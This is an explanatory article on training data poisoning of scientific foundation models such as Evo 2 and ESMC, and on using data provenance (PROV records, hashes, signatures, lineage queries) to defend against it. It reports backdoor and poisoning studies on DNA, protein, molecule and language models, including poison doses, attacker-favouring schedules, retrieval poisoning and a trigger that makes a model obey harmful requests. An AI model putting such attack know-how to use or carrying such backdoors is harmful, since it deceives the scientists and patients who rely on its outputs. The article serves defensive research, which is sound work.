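# Using data provenance to defend scientific models against training data poisoning

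## What are training data poisoning and data provenance?

Training data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine learning model learns. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, what people and programs did to it, and who was responsible. Both matter in science because many scientific models learn from public collections to which thousands of laboratories contribute. Scientists already keep provenance records for much of this data, mainly so that others can check or repeat an analysis. More recently, researchers have asked whether these records can also protect models from poisoning, which depends on how both the models and the records work.

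### Scientific models

A scientific model is a machine learning model that researchers train on scientific data to predict, classify or generate something in their field. One example is Evo 2, a genomic model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners. It reads DNA as a string of four letters (A, C, G and T, the nucleotides) and predicts each letter from the ones before it. It learns without a list of genes or diseases, but its predictions can still help identify harmful mutations, because a mutation that makes a sequence much less probable under the model is more likely to be harmful. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a preprint later published in *Nature* in 2026, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used this to score mutations in BRCA1, a gene in which some variants sharply raise the risk of breast cancer. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion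 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

ESMC does something similar for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. *ESM Cambrian*, the model's announcement from the nonprofit biomedical research organisation Biohub, describes hiding some of the amino acids in a sequence and training the model to predict them. Biohub (2026) reports that the training data contained about 2.8 billion sequences. Its researchers then built a second model, ESMFold2, on top of ESMC and used it to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Laboratory tests confirmed the binding.

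Evo 2 and ESMC are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. A fault in the training data can therefore affect people who never saw that data.

### From a public repository to a trained model

Suppose a laboratory sequences a fungus and deposits the genome with the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank and other public repositories. The Evo 2 team's description of its training corpus, all the data the model learned from, gives a good idea of what happens next.

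On 31 May 2024, Brixi and colleagues downloaded NCBI's reference genomes for eukaryotes, the group that includes fungi, plants and animals, leaving out a few irregular classes. The download contained 16,704 genomes and an estimated 10.7 trillion letters. To remove near-duplicates, they estimated the genetic distance between every pair of genomes, grouped those that differed by less than about 1%, and kept one genome from each group, preferring more complete and longer ones. This left 15,148 genomes. They then removed uncertain letters at the ends of sequences, regions that annotators had marked as centromeres, fragments under 10,000 letters, and fragments in which more than 5% of the letters were uncertain. The final set held 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion letters, about a tenth fewer genomes and a third fewer letters than the original download.

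Other teams use different similarity thresholds to define duplicates. Biohub grouped proteins at 70% sequence identity, which left 83 million clusters from one source database, 372 million from another and about 2 billion from a third.

Even if the fungal genome survives all this, it enters the model in a different form from the one the laboratory deposited. A program first cuts the model's input into units called tokens. In Evo 2 each letter is one token, while some other genomic models use blocks of six letters. The Evo 2 team also joined fragments with special marker characters and, for the later part of training, inserted tags naming the organism's place in the tree of life. Where a genome came with gene annotations, they added separate copies of the regions around its genes and of its RNA transcripts, and they switched half of the gene-region sequences to the opposite DNA strand. One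 deposit can thus reach the training files in several versions, none of them identical to the original. Tracing training sequences back to that laboratory therefore requires a record of these steps, because comparing files will not be enough.

Pre-training follows, the first long training run on the broad corpus. Evo 2's pre-training had two phases. The first used stretches of 8,192 tokens, and the second lengthened them step by step to a million. The training program samples some parts of the corpus more often than others. According to Arc Institute's description of the dataset, extracts around genes make up 22% of the tokens available in the first phase but 35% of the tokens drawn for training. DNA recovered in bulk from environmental samples makes up 46% of the available tokens but 24% of those drawn. The share of a corpus that an attacker controls can therefore be quite different from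 the share of training that the attacker influences.

The last stage is fine-tuning, a shorter training run that adapts the model to a task. A related method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal representations. Brixi and colleagues did this for BRCA1 using 3,893 mutations that earlier experiments had labelled as damaging or not, and held back a fifth of them for testing. One wrong label in a set of that size matters far more than one wrong letter among the trillions used in pre-training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that different organisations commonly handle data collection, training and deployment. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public model therefore usually relies on pre-training data it did not assemble.

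### Poisoning, contamination and backdoors

Contamination is wrong or misplaced data that enters a corpus without intent to harm. Public sequence data contained such errors long before anyone worried about attacks on models. Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, compared sequences in the main public databases against one another and found more than two million with the wrong label. A typical case is bacterial DNA that got into an animal sample and was entered in the database under the animal's name.

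Curators have since removed much of the contamination. NCBI's screening tool, FCS-GX, has processed 1.6 million GenBank assemblies, and contamination in RefSeq, NCBI's curated collection, is down to 0.01% of all letters, according to *ParaRef*, a 2025 study of parasite genomes. The study also describes contamination as still pervasive in less well-curated groups, including parasites. The clean-up relied on a simple piece of provenance, the depositor's name. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* reports that the curators consulted the original submitters, suppressed the foreign sequences with their permission, and issued new versions with a public comment on the change. When they could not reach a submitter, they suppressed the sequences only in RefSeq and left the original deposit unchanged.

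Poisoning is deliberate, whereas contamination is accidental. The depositor of a contaminated record is usually glad to hear about the error, but a poisoner has every reason to lie about where a record came from. A poisoner also chooses the records, the alterations and the timing, and can study the filters in advance. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adds that a subtly altered stretch of DNA looks like any other, whereas a person reading a doctored paragraph of text may notice that something is off. It also points out that the big repositories built their submission systems for throughput and broad participation, with little thought for hostile depositors.

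Poisoners can have different goals. In what NIST calls an availability attack, they try to make the model worse at everything so that people stop using it. In an early example, researchers created spam messages full of words common in legitimate email, and a spam filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail. Crude versions may require poisoning a large fraction of the data, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal them because accuracy falls overall.

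A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Koilakos and colleagues have since planted backdoors in DNA models using poisoned sequences that made up less than 1% of the corpus. Targeted attacks fall between availability attacks and backdoors. They need no trigger and change the model's output on a few chosen inputs, such as variants in one region of one gene.

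Standard accuracy tests often miss backdoors because test inputs rarely contain the trigger. Inspecting the data may not reveal them either. NIST cites a theoretical result that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack. This is a good reason to look for evidence outside the data, such as its history. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against and lists provenance among the protections, along with access controls and data cleaning.

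### Provenance, lineage, hashes and signatures

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such histories, *PROV-DM* (2013). It treats provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing or delivering a piece of data. For the fungal genome, this would include the laboratory, the sequencing machine, the assembly software, the date of deposit, and the program that later filtered it for training.

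Lineage is the part of provenance that records which data came from which. For example, it might record that training sequence 48,211 was cut from version 2 of the fungal genome. An investigator can follow such links backward, from a suspicious training sequence to the deposit behind it, or forward, from a bad deposit to every training file and model that drew on it. Recording lineage takes some judgement, because a process can use data that its output does not derive from. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it. The painter used that paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the final corpus does not derive from the thousands of genomes that a filtering program reads and discards.

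A provenance record needs protection against later editing, and most schemes for protecting it start from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data changes. A toy hash for DNA could assign A, C, G and T the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, multiply each letter's value by its position, and add up the results. The sequence GATTACA gives 57. Changing the C to a G raises the total to 63, so anyone who recorded the 57 beforehand can tell that the sequence has changed. The toy hash would not stop an attacker, though, because ACTTACA also gives 57. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as the widely used SHA-256, so that finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the input is one gene or a whole corpus.

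A hash alone does not show who vouched for the data. An attacker who can replace both a file and the hash published next to it can make them match. A digital signature makes this substitution detectable. The depositor computes the signature from the file's hash using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone who holds the private key can produce it. If the fungal laboratory signs its genome and someone later alters one letter of the copy on a mirror site, the check fails. However, a thief who has copied the laboratory's private key can sign an altered genome that passes the check, because the check confirms only which key was used, not who used it.

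### Unchanged, attributable, true

Discussions of data security often conflate three separate questions: whether the data is unchanged, who supplied it, and whether it is true.

Provenance can show whether data has changed. A matching hash, for example, shows that a file has not changed since someone first hashed it. If the file was already poisoned by then, it will still pass every later check. This is consistent with NIST's advice to clean the dataset first, then protect it with provenance and integrity measures.

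Provenance also bears directly on who supplied the data, through signatures and account records, subject to stolen keys and false names.

Provenance gives only indirect evidence that data are true. If all two million mislabelled sequences that Steinegger and Salzberg found had carried a valid hash and a valid signature from the laboratory that deposited them, every check would have passed and the labels would still have been wrong. Provenance can, however, help a curator estimate how likely a record is to be correct. W3C notes that people trust data from a respected independent organisation more than data from a lobby group, and an established scientist's claim more than a new student's. A curator can also use provenance to see which records are independent of one another, since agreement between two unconnected laboratories is stronger evidence than agreement between two uploads from the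 same one. These clues are useful but can mislead, because a careful attacker can build up a good reputation and an honest laboratory can make a mistake.

### An invented corpus, and four jobs for provenance

The running example from here on is a hypothetical corpus of 10 million sequence records from 5,000 depositing accounts, an average of 2,000 records per account. A source group is all the records in a corpus that share an origin, which in this example means all the records from one account.

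An attacker with one average account controls 0.02% of this corpus. To supply 1% of it, or 100,000 records, the attacker would need 50 such accounts, or a few unusually large ones. Grouping records by account also reduces the work of checking them. At one minute per record, reviewing the whole corpus would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. At one hour per account, it would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of such work, which a small team could manage. This saving depends on the accounts belonging to real, separate depositors.

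A provenance system for this corpus might do four jobs. First, it might prevent poisoning by keeping out any record that has changed since its depositor signed it or that comes from an account whose owner nobody can identify. Second, it might help detect poisoning before training, for instance when 50 accounts opened in the same week all deposit variants of the same gene. Third, if poisoned records get through and the model later misbehaves, it might help investigators trace the misbehaviour to particular training records, then to the account that deposited them, and then to that account's other 2,000 or so records and every other model that used them. That first step, from misbehaviour to training records, takes more than provenance, and NIST describes a technique for it called poison forensics. Fourth, it might deter poisoning, because a depositor who expects investigators to connect a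 poisoned record to a real name and institution has something to lose, unlike one who can open an account with a throwaway email address.

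## How does bad data get into scientific training corpora, and how much does it take?

How well provenance can do these jobs depends partly on how much poisoned data an attack takes. An attacker who needs 1% of the invented corpus has to fill about 50 average accounts, a pattern large enough for curators to look for, but one who needs only 250 records can put them in a single account alongside 1,750 honest ones. Researchers have measured the amount needed for models of DNA, proteins, small molecules and text by poisoning private copies of the data. These experiments show what poisoned data does once it is in the training files, but not how easily someone could get it there. The best evidence on that comes from the long record of accidental contamination.

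### DNA

Koilakos and colleagues trained two DNA models from scratch on partly poisoned data. One was a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, and the other was an 800-million-parameter version of GENERator, which reads DNA in blocks of six letters. They tried three triggers on each model: a motif found near the start of many genes, a binding site for a protein that helps organise chromosomes, and a short sequence absent from the training genomes. They counted the backdoor as active when the trigger made the model produce exactly the sequence they had planted.

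No trigger worked while poisoned examples made up less than about 0.35% of the training samples the model had seen. Above that level, success rates rose steeply. In the Evo 2 version, the binding-site trigger worked on 2% of test prompts when 0.35% of the samples were poisoned, 14% at 0.42%, more than 80% at about 0.6%, and all of them at 0.69%. Five of the six combinations of model and trigger had passed 90% success by about 1%. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models performed almost identically.

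The sixth combination, the gene-start motif in GENERator, never worked, even at 2%, because too much ordinary data contradicted the attack. GENERator splits that trigger into two tokens, and the second is the third most common token in the corpus, with about 31 million occurrences. The model saw about 27,000 poisoned examples, so for every example that taught it the attacker's continuation, more than 1,100 taught it a normal one. For the two triggers that did work in GENERator, there were roughly 225 and 250 normal examples per poisoned one.

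These percentages count whole training samples, and an attack may change only a small part of each. A GENERator sample is about 98,000 letters long, and the researchers altered about 1,000 of them, so poisoning 1% of samples changes only about 0.01% of letters. The thresholds also come from single training runs in which the poisoned examples grew denser towards the end. This favours the attacker because little clean training follows to dilute the effect, and Koilakos and colleagues call their minimum doses lower bounds for this reason. The models were also small. The Evo 2 version had about one four-hundredth of the parameters of the largest Evo 2 and was trained on about one four-hundredth as much DNA.

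The backdoors were also less precise than an attacker might want. With one letter changed, the binding-site and artificial triggers still worked between 26% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. A natural variant of the binding site could therefore set off the backdoor by accident. This would harm people the attacker did not intend to target, but it would also give defenders a better chance of noticing the backdoor.

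Poisoning a model during fine-tuning took a larger share of the data but a much smaller amount. Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 50,000 sequences from ClinVar, the main public archive of clinically interpreted human variants. When they poisoned 860 of these sequences, 11.8% of the model's responses to the trigger reproduced the planted sequence. When they poisoned 1,720, or 3.4% of the fine-tuning set, 76% did. An average account in the invented corpus holds more than 1,720 records.

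The same researchers also corrupted labels without changing the DNA. They trained a BRCA1 classifier much like the Evo 2 team's, using 3,644 variants that a laboratory experiment had labelled. They measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful variant a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score harmless variants as riskier than harmful ones.

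With correct labels, the AUROC was 0.849 in each of two regions of the gene. Swapping every label in one region lowered its AUROC to 0.415, while the AUROC in the unaltered region fell only to 0.791. This was an extreme case, as the 1,736 swapped labels made up 47.6% of the training data. Swapping 10% of the first region's labels lowered its AUROC only to 0.826, and swapping 40% lowered it to 0.793.

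The extreme case is more realistic than it sounds because all the labels came from one published experiment, and anyone who could replace that one file would control every label. The researchers scored the classifier against the original labels, which a laboratory with only the replaced file would not have. Swapping every label turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so that laboratory would measure 0.585 in the affected region. The classifier would look weak, and the laboratory might never learn that its predictions were reversed. Comparing the file with a hash of the original, kept somewhere the attacker could not reach, would reveal the swap.

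### Proteins

The same group at the University of Texas at Austin has since run similar experiments on proteins, reported in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026). They trained 24 poisoned models and two clean ones, each with about 300 million parameters, on UniRef50, a public collection of protein sequences. They used two model designs, two triggers, three planted sequences and two schedules for the poisoned examples. By the end of training, every poisoned model reproduced at least nine-tenths of the planted sequence in 94% to 100% of its responses to the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models were almost indistinguishable.

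The number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the timetable. On the even timetable, one training example in a hundred was poisoned throughout, and the models needed between about 5,000 and 12,500 poisoned examples before the backdoor worked more than half the time. On the rising timetable, poisoned examples were almost absent at first and became more common as training went on, for a final share of one in a thousand. The models then needed only 200 to 1,000 poisoned examples to reach the same point.

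Much of this gap probably comes from how far training had progressed. On the even timetable, a model reaches its 5,000th poisoned example after about 4% of its training and its 12,500th after about 11%. On the rising timetable, it reaches its 200th after 13% and its 1,000th after 29%. By then it has learned much more about proteins and may pick up a new association faster. Koilakos and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that on the rising timetable they tested the models soon after a relatively dense run of poisoned examples. Under either explanation, neither the count nor the share of poisoned examples from one experiment can be safely applied to a model with a different timetable. Developers often change the mix of data partway through training, as the Evo 2 team did for its second phase, so a provenance record that shows which data went in but not when would miss part of what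 determines an attacker's influence.

The researchers also attacked ProDVa, a protein design system, without changing its training. ProDVa takes a written request, looks up the 16 most similar descriptions in a collection of 712,248 proteins, and builds a new protein partly from fragments of those 16 proteins. The researchers added one record to the collection, with a description that closely matched a given request. The system retrieved it for 58% of requests in the benchmark's standard wording and 97% of requests in ordinary language. When the system retrieved the record, the resulting protein changed 62% of the time, and in about a fifth of cases it acquired the planted part. A record with the same sequence and an unrelated description had no effect, because the system never retrieved it.

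An attacker who knows the request in advance may therefore need only one record. Without assuming that knowledge, the researchers added 1,500 records with broadly worded descriptions, and the system retrieved at least one of them for 14% of standard requests and 60% of ordinary ones. This kind of poisoning is easier to undo than a backdoor in a trained model, since the operator can delete the records. Research agents that look up datasets face a similar risk.

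### Small molecules

Chemistry software can screen training data for tampering, because many arbitrary edits to a molecule produce something that cannot exist. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, tested whether this screening stops backdoors. A typical training record holds the molecule twice, once as text and once as a graph of atoms and bonds. Their rule, ChemGuard, admits a record only if standard software can read the text as a valid molecule and the graph matches it. They applied the rule to four public datasets, which cover passage into the brain, inhibition of a particular enzyme, drug side effects and toxicity. In each, they tried to poison 10% of the training records so that the model would give any molecule containing the trigger a label of the attacker's choice.

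Only about 5% to 26% of the poisoned records from four earlier attack methods passed the check. On the toxicity data, the check reduced the most successful method's success rate from 97% of test molecules to 23%. It helped less on the brain and side-effect data, where the earlier attacks still worked about half the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then built an attack that produces only valid molecules and favours those that resemble genuine members of the target class. Every poisoned record passed, and the attack worked on 69% to 99% of test molecules, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary molecules fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and only the largest drops would be likely to attract attention. A poisoning rate of 10% is high compared with the DNA and protein studies, but these benchmark datasets are so small that 10% is a few hundred records or fewer.

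The check is worth running because it takes little effort and removes careless attacks, but it tests only whether a molecule could exist. Provenance is needed to determine whether anyone measured the property on the molecule's label, and who did. Koilakos and colleagues warn in the protein study, however, that provenance alone cannot establish whether someone manipulated a plausible sequence.

### Text

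Language models are relevant because scientists use them and because researchers have tested poisoning on them at a larger scale. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, following a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

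One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether this held in other settings. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, this time to make it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and little on the rate. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

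Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied an attack that uses no trigger. They put medical misinformation into The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and measured how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The researchers had generated the 2,000 articles of misinformation for US$5.

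A rise of 4.8% is small compared with the effect of a backdoor that works almost every time, but it affects ordinary users who never type a trigger. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. Much of the corpus came from reputable sources, but this did not protect the models. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, which are collections of biomedical literature. The researchers' defence, which compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, caught 91.9% of harmful content. However, it leaves the bad articles in the corpus, where the next model can train on them.

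### A fixed number or a fixed share

TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues as estimating that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times larger, which assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues, however, found that their backdoors needed a roughly fixed number of documents regardless of corpus size.

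A defender's task differs greatly under these assumptions. Suppose an attack on the invented corpus requires poisoning 0.35% of its 10 million records. That is 35,000 records, as many as 17 or 18 average accounts hold. A curator can limit how much any one account contributes and investigate groups of accounts that look related. If the corpus grows tenfold, the attacker has to produce ten times as many poisoned records. Now suppose the attack requires only 250 records. That is an eighth of one average account, so no reasonable limit on account size would prevent it. Growth in the corpus then helps the attacker, who still needs only 250 records and has more places to put them.

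Random checking is a reasonable defence against an attack that needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, but a poor one against an attack that needs only a fixed number of records. Suppose a reviewer can always recognise a poisoned record and spends one minute on each record. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 35,000 poisoned records, the reviewer needs to sample about 860 records at random, which takes two working days. If there are only 250 poisoned records, the reviewer needs to sample about 120,000, which takes a year. Finding one of 250 in a corpus ten times larger takes ten years. A defender against a fixed-number attack therefore needs some way to decide which records to check first, and provenance is one source of clues.

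Which assumption is right may depend on the attack. Almost nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow a rare trigger, so adding clean text does little to weaken the association. Misinformation about vaccines, however, is contradicted by accurate articles on vaccines, and a larger corpus contains more of those. The failed trigger in GENERator fits this explanation, since it ended in a token that the model had seen millions of times in ordinary DNA. But nobody has tested the idea by running both kinds of attack across a range of corpus sizes.

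It is still unclear whether poisoning a scientific model takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of samples. The two DNA models needed similar shares, but each saw between one and three million training samples in total, so they also needed similar numbers, and the experiment doesn't show which one matters. In the small Evo 2 model, 1% of the training samples came to at most about 29,000, or 236 million letters of DNA. If an attack on the full Evo 2 also took 1%, the attacker would need to supply 93 billion letters. If it took the same number of samples as in the small model, 236 million letters would be enough, or 0.0025% of the total.

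Several other things remain uncertain:

- **Model size.** Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the DNA and protein researchers stopped below one billion when training from scratch. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion.
- **Later training.** In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had arrived. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a finished assistant.
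- **The planted behaviour.** Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed sequence are simple things to learn. A subtler behaviour, such as misjudging one class of variants only in certain patients, might take more examples.
- **Filtering.** The DNA, protein and large text experiments placed poisoned examples directly in the training data, after the point at which a real pipeline would have removed duplicates and low-quality records. The molecular study shows how much an early check can matter, at least against attackers who have not prepared for it.

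Counts of training examples can also mislead a defender who thinks in terms of deposits, because one deposit can contain many examples. A single genome of 30 million letters yields about 3,700 examples of the length used in the small Evo 2 model, so an attack that needs thousands of poisoned examples might need only a few deposits, or even one.

### What gets in by accident

These numbers matter more because, as the history of contamination suggests, repositories do not reliably keep bad data out. In *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*, NCBI researchers report 36.8 billion letters of suspected contamination in GenBank and its partner archives in April 2023, or 0.16% of the total. That is slightly more than 0.35% of all the DNA in Evo 2's training run. So public archives have already accidentally taken in roughly as much wrong data as the DNA study's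 threshold.

Half of the contamination came from 161 genomes, the worst of which contained 4.5 billion foreign letters. New submissions kept adding more. In 2022, NCBI's older screening system flagged 20,739 of 170,621 submitted genomes, including more than a third of those from eukaryotes. The newer tool found about four times as much contamination in recent submissions as the older one did. The contaminated share of the archive stayed roughly level from 2017 to 2023, even as sequencing methods improved.

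Some of the contamination came from the handling of physical samples. The researchers traced 10 million letters of maize DNA to cornstarch that someone had used as an absorbent when shipping samples. They also found 813 million letters resembling the DNA of an alga that lives inside corals. All but about 10 million of these were in genomes of corals and similar simple animals from a single submitter. Bird, insect and plant genomes that the same submitter released at about the same time also contained the alga's DNA, although it does not live in any of those organisms. The researchers concluded that samples had probably mixed during preparation or sequencing. They could work this out because the archive records who submitted each genome and when. A defender against poisoning would use the same kind of reasoning about groups of data that share a source.

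Errors also spread from one record to another. According to *Diversity and Distribution of Mites (ACARI) Revealed by Contamination Survey*, several GenBank records that describe termite genes actually contain mite DNA, and such errors probably pass from contaminated genomes into the gene records derived from them. Contaminated records can also cause clean ones to be flagged. Steinegger and Salzberg's tool flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome as contamination, but NCBI's researchers found that these sequences matched a supposed plant sequence that was itself contaminated with mouse DNA. Lupo, Van Vlierberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination in Reference Sequence Databases*, warn that detection methods can give widely different estimates of contamination, yet most genomic studies rely on only one method.

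Other errors are in the label. *DNA barcoding of the National Museum of Natural History reptile tissue holdings* describes a sequence that was filed under a skink (a lizard) but is a 97% match to a copepod (a tiny crustacean). A simple database search would have caught it. A "complete" label does not guarantee quality either. *Unexpected cross-species contamination in genome sequencing projects* reports foreign DNA in a gonorrhoea genome that its submitters had deposited as complete.

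In May 2023, NCBI began phasing in its newer screen for incoming genomes. The screen should reduce accidental contamination but is less likely to stop poisoning. It looks for DNA from the wrong organism, and its developers say it under-reports sequences that join DNA from two sources because they tuned it to avoid false alarms. It would probably miss a short altered stretch inside otherwise genuine DNA, as in the poisoning experiments. The archives' rules also help a poisoner once the data is in, because the submitter whose permission the curators need may be the attacker.

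Scientific text has similar problems. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" describes no real technique, yet it has appeared in about 20 published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. A translation error probably contributed to later uses, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave language models passages from the original articles and found that GPT-3 and some later models completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. They concluded that the phrase had most likely entered through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They had to infer this by comparing models and what is known of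 their training data, but a developer with good lineage records could have looked up the source.

Test data that leaks into the training data is another kind of contamination. It makes a model look better than it is, because the model has already seen some of the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Related records can leak answers even when they are not exact duplicates. In the protein study, Koilakos and colleagues had to cut long proteins into pieces before training, and they kept all the pieces of a protein on the same side of the split so that a model could not be trained on one half and tested on the other. This requires a record of which protein each piece came from, which is the simplest form of lineage. Separating training and test data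 by source also helps against poisoning, because a test set from the same source as the training set may contain the same corrupted labels, as in the BRCA1 example.

### Where bad data can enter

The routes into a corpus differ in who can use them and what records an investigator is likely to find afterwards. Souly and colleagues point to two easily overlooked routes, web pages that anyone can edit and outside contractors who write fine-tuning data. The last column of the table lists the records that ordinary good practice would leave, though a determined attacker may have falsified some of them.

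| Entry point | Who could use it | Record that would normally exist |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit in a public repository | Anyone who can open a submitter account | Accession number, submitter's name, date, version history and public comments |
| Sample collection, shipping and sequencing | Laboratory staff, though most known cases are accidents | Laboratory notebooks and instrument logs, which seldom accompany the deposit |
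| Annotation copied from older records | Anyone whose earlier record the annotation software relies on | Software version and, in some databases, the source of each annotation |
| Shared file of labels or measurements | The file's maintainers, or an intruder who can replace it | The original publication and version number, plus a hash if the maintainers published one |
| Web page on a dataset's download list | The page's editors, or whoever controls its address | Web address and download date, plus an edit history on sites such as Wikipedia |
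| Journal article or preprint | Its authors or, by accident, whoever digitises or translates it | Article identifier, authors' names, dates and any corrections |
| Fine-tuning data from contractors | The contractor's staff, or someone who infiltrates them | Contracts and task logs, usually private |
| Filtering, mixing and splitting of the corpus | The developer's staff, and AI agents with access | Code history and run logs, if the developer keeps them |
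| Collection that a model searches while in use | Anyone who can add a record | Log of additions and retrievals, if the operator keeps one |

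## What do scientific provenance systems record?

An investigator who suspects that a training sequence was poisoned may have to combine a repository's submission record, a filtering program's log and the developer's notes on a training run. These records usually come in different formats, from organisations that have never worked together. W3C's PROV standards, which include *PROV-DM*, give them a common vocabulary, and most systems that scientists use to record their computations build on PROV.

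### The PROV data model

PROV describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a dataset or a tissue sample. An activity, such as sequencing, filtering or training, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. A revised file counts as a new entity with its own history.

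Six relations do most of the work of connecting them:

- **used** links an activity to an entity it drew on.
- **wasGeneratedBy** links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- **wasDerivedFrom** links an entity to an earlier entity that shaped it. These links make up the lineage.
- **wasAssociatedWith** links an activity to an agent who had a role in it.
- **wasAttributedTo** links an entity to an agent responsible for it.
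- **actedOnBehalfOf** links an agent to another agent who gave it the task and who keeps some of the responsibility.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) introduces these relations with an example in which a blogger thinks she has found an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the record back from the article to the chart, the man who compiled it, the company he worked for, and the government dataset he used. Although the statements come from several organisations, she can follow them as one chain because they all use the same relations.

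The same can be done for the invented corpus. Suppose account 417 deposits 2,000 records, and a filtering program removes the 60 that are shorter than 300 letters. Mira, a data engineer, runs the program. In PROV-N, W3C's notation for human readers, the record could look like this:

```
entity(ex:deposit417, [ex:records=2000])
entity(ex:filtered417, [ex:records=1940])
activity(ex:filter1, 2026-03-02T09:00:00, 2026-03-02T09:04:00)
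agent(ex:account417)
agent(ex:lengthFilter, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="2.1"])
agent(ex:mira, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

wasAttributedTo(ex:deposit417, ex:account417)
used(ex:filter1, ex:deposit417, 2026-03-02T09:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:filtered417, ex:filter1, 2026-03-02T09:04:00)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:filtered417, ex:deposit417)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:filter1, ex:lengthFilter, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:lengthFilter, ex:mira)
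```

The prefix "ex:" marks names made up for this example, and "prov:" marks W3C's terms. The dash stands for an omitted optional item, here the plan that the program followed.

A backward query starts from a suspicious file and looks for its source. In SPARQL, a common query language for this kind of data, it could be:

```
SELECT ?who WHERE {
  ex:filtered417 prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?source .
  ?source prov:wasAttributedTo ?who }
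```

The database finds everything from which the filtered file derives, then the agent responsible for it, and returns account 417. A forward query starts from a suspicious account and looks for everything it has affected:

```
SELECT ?affected WHERE {
  ?source prov:wasAttributedTo ex:account417 .
  ?affected prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?source }
```

Here the query returns the filtered file. The plus sign makes the database follow any number of derivation links, so if the record continued through later steps to a trained model, the same query would also return the model.

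### Recording a machine learning project

Nobody could write such statements by hand for a real corpus, so software has to generate them. ProvLake, from IBM Research and its academic partners, does this for a whole project, from raw scientific files to a trained model. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020) explains that people first describe each processing step's input datasets, parameters, expected outputs and storage locations in a configuration file. They also add calls to ProvLake in the code before and after the step. ProvLake then automatically records the actual parameter values, references to the input and output data, the start and end times, and details of the computer. It gives every value an identifier so that it can connect the step that produced a value to later steps that use it.

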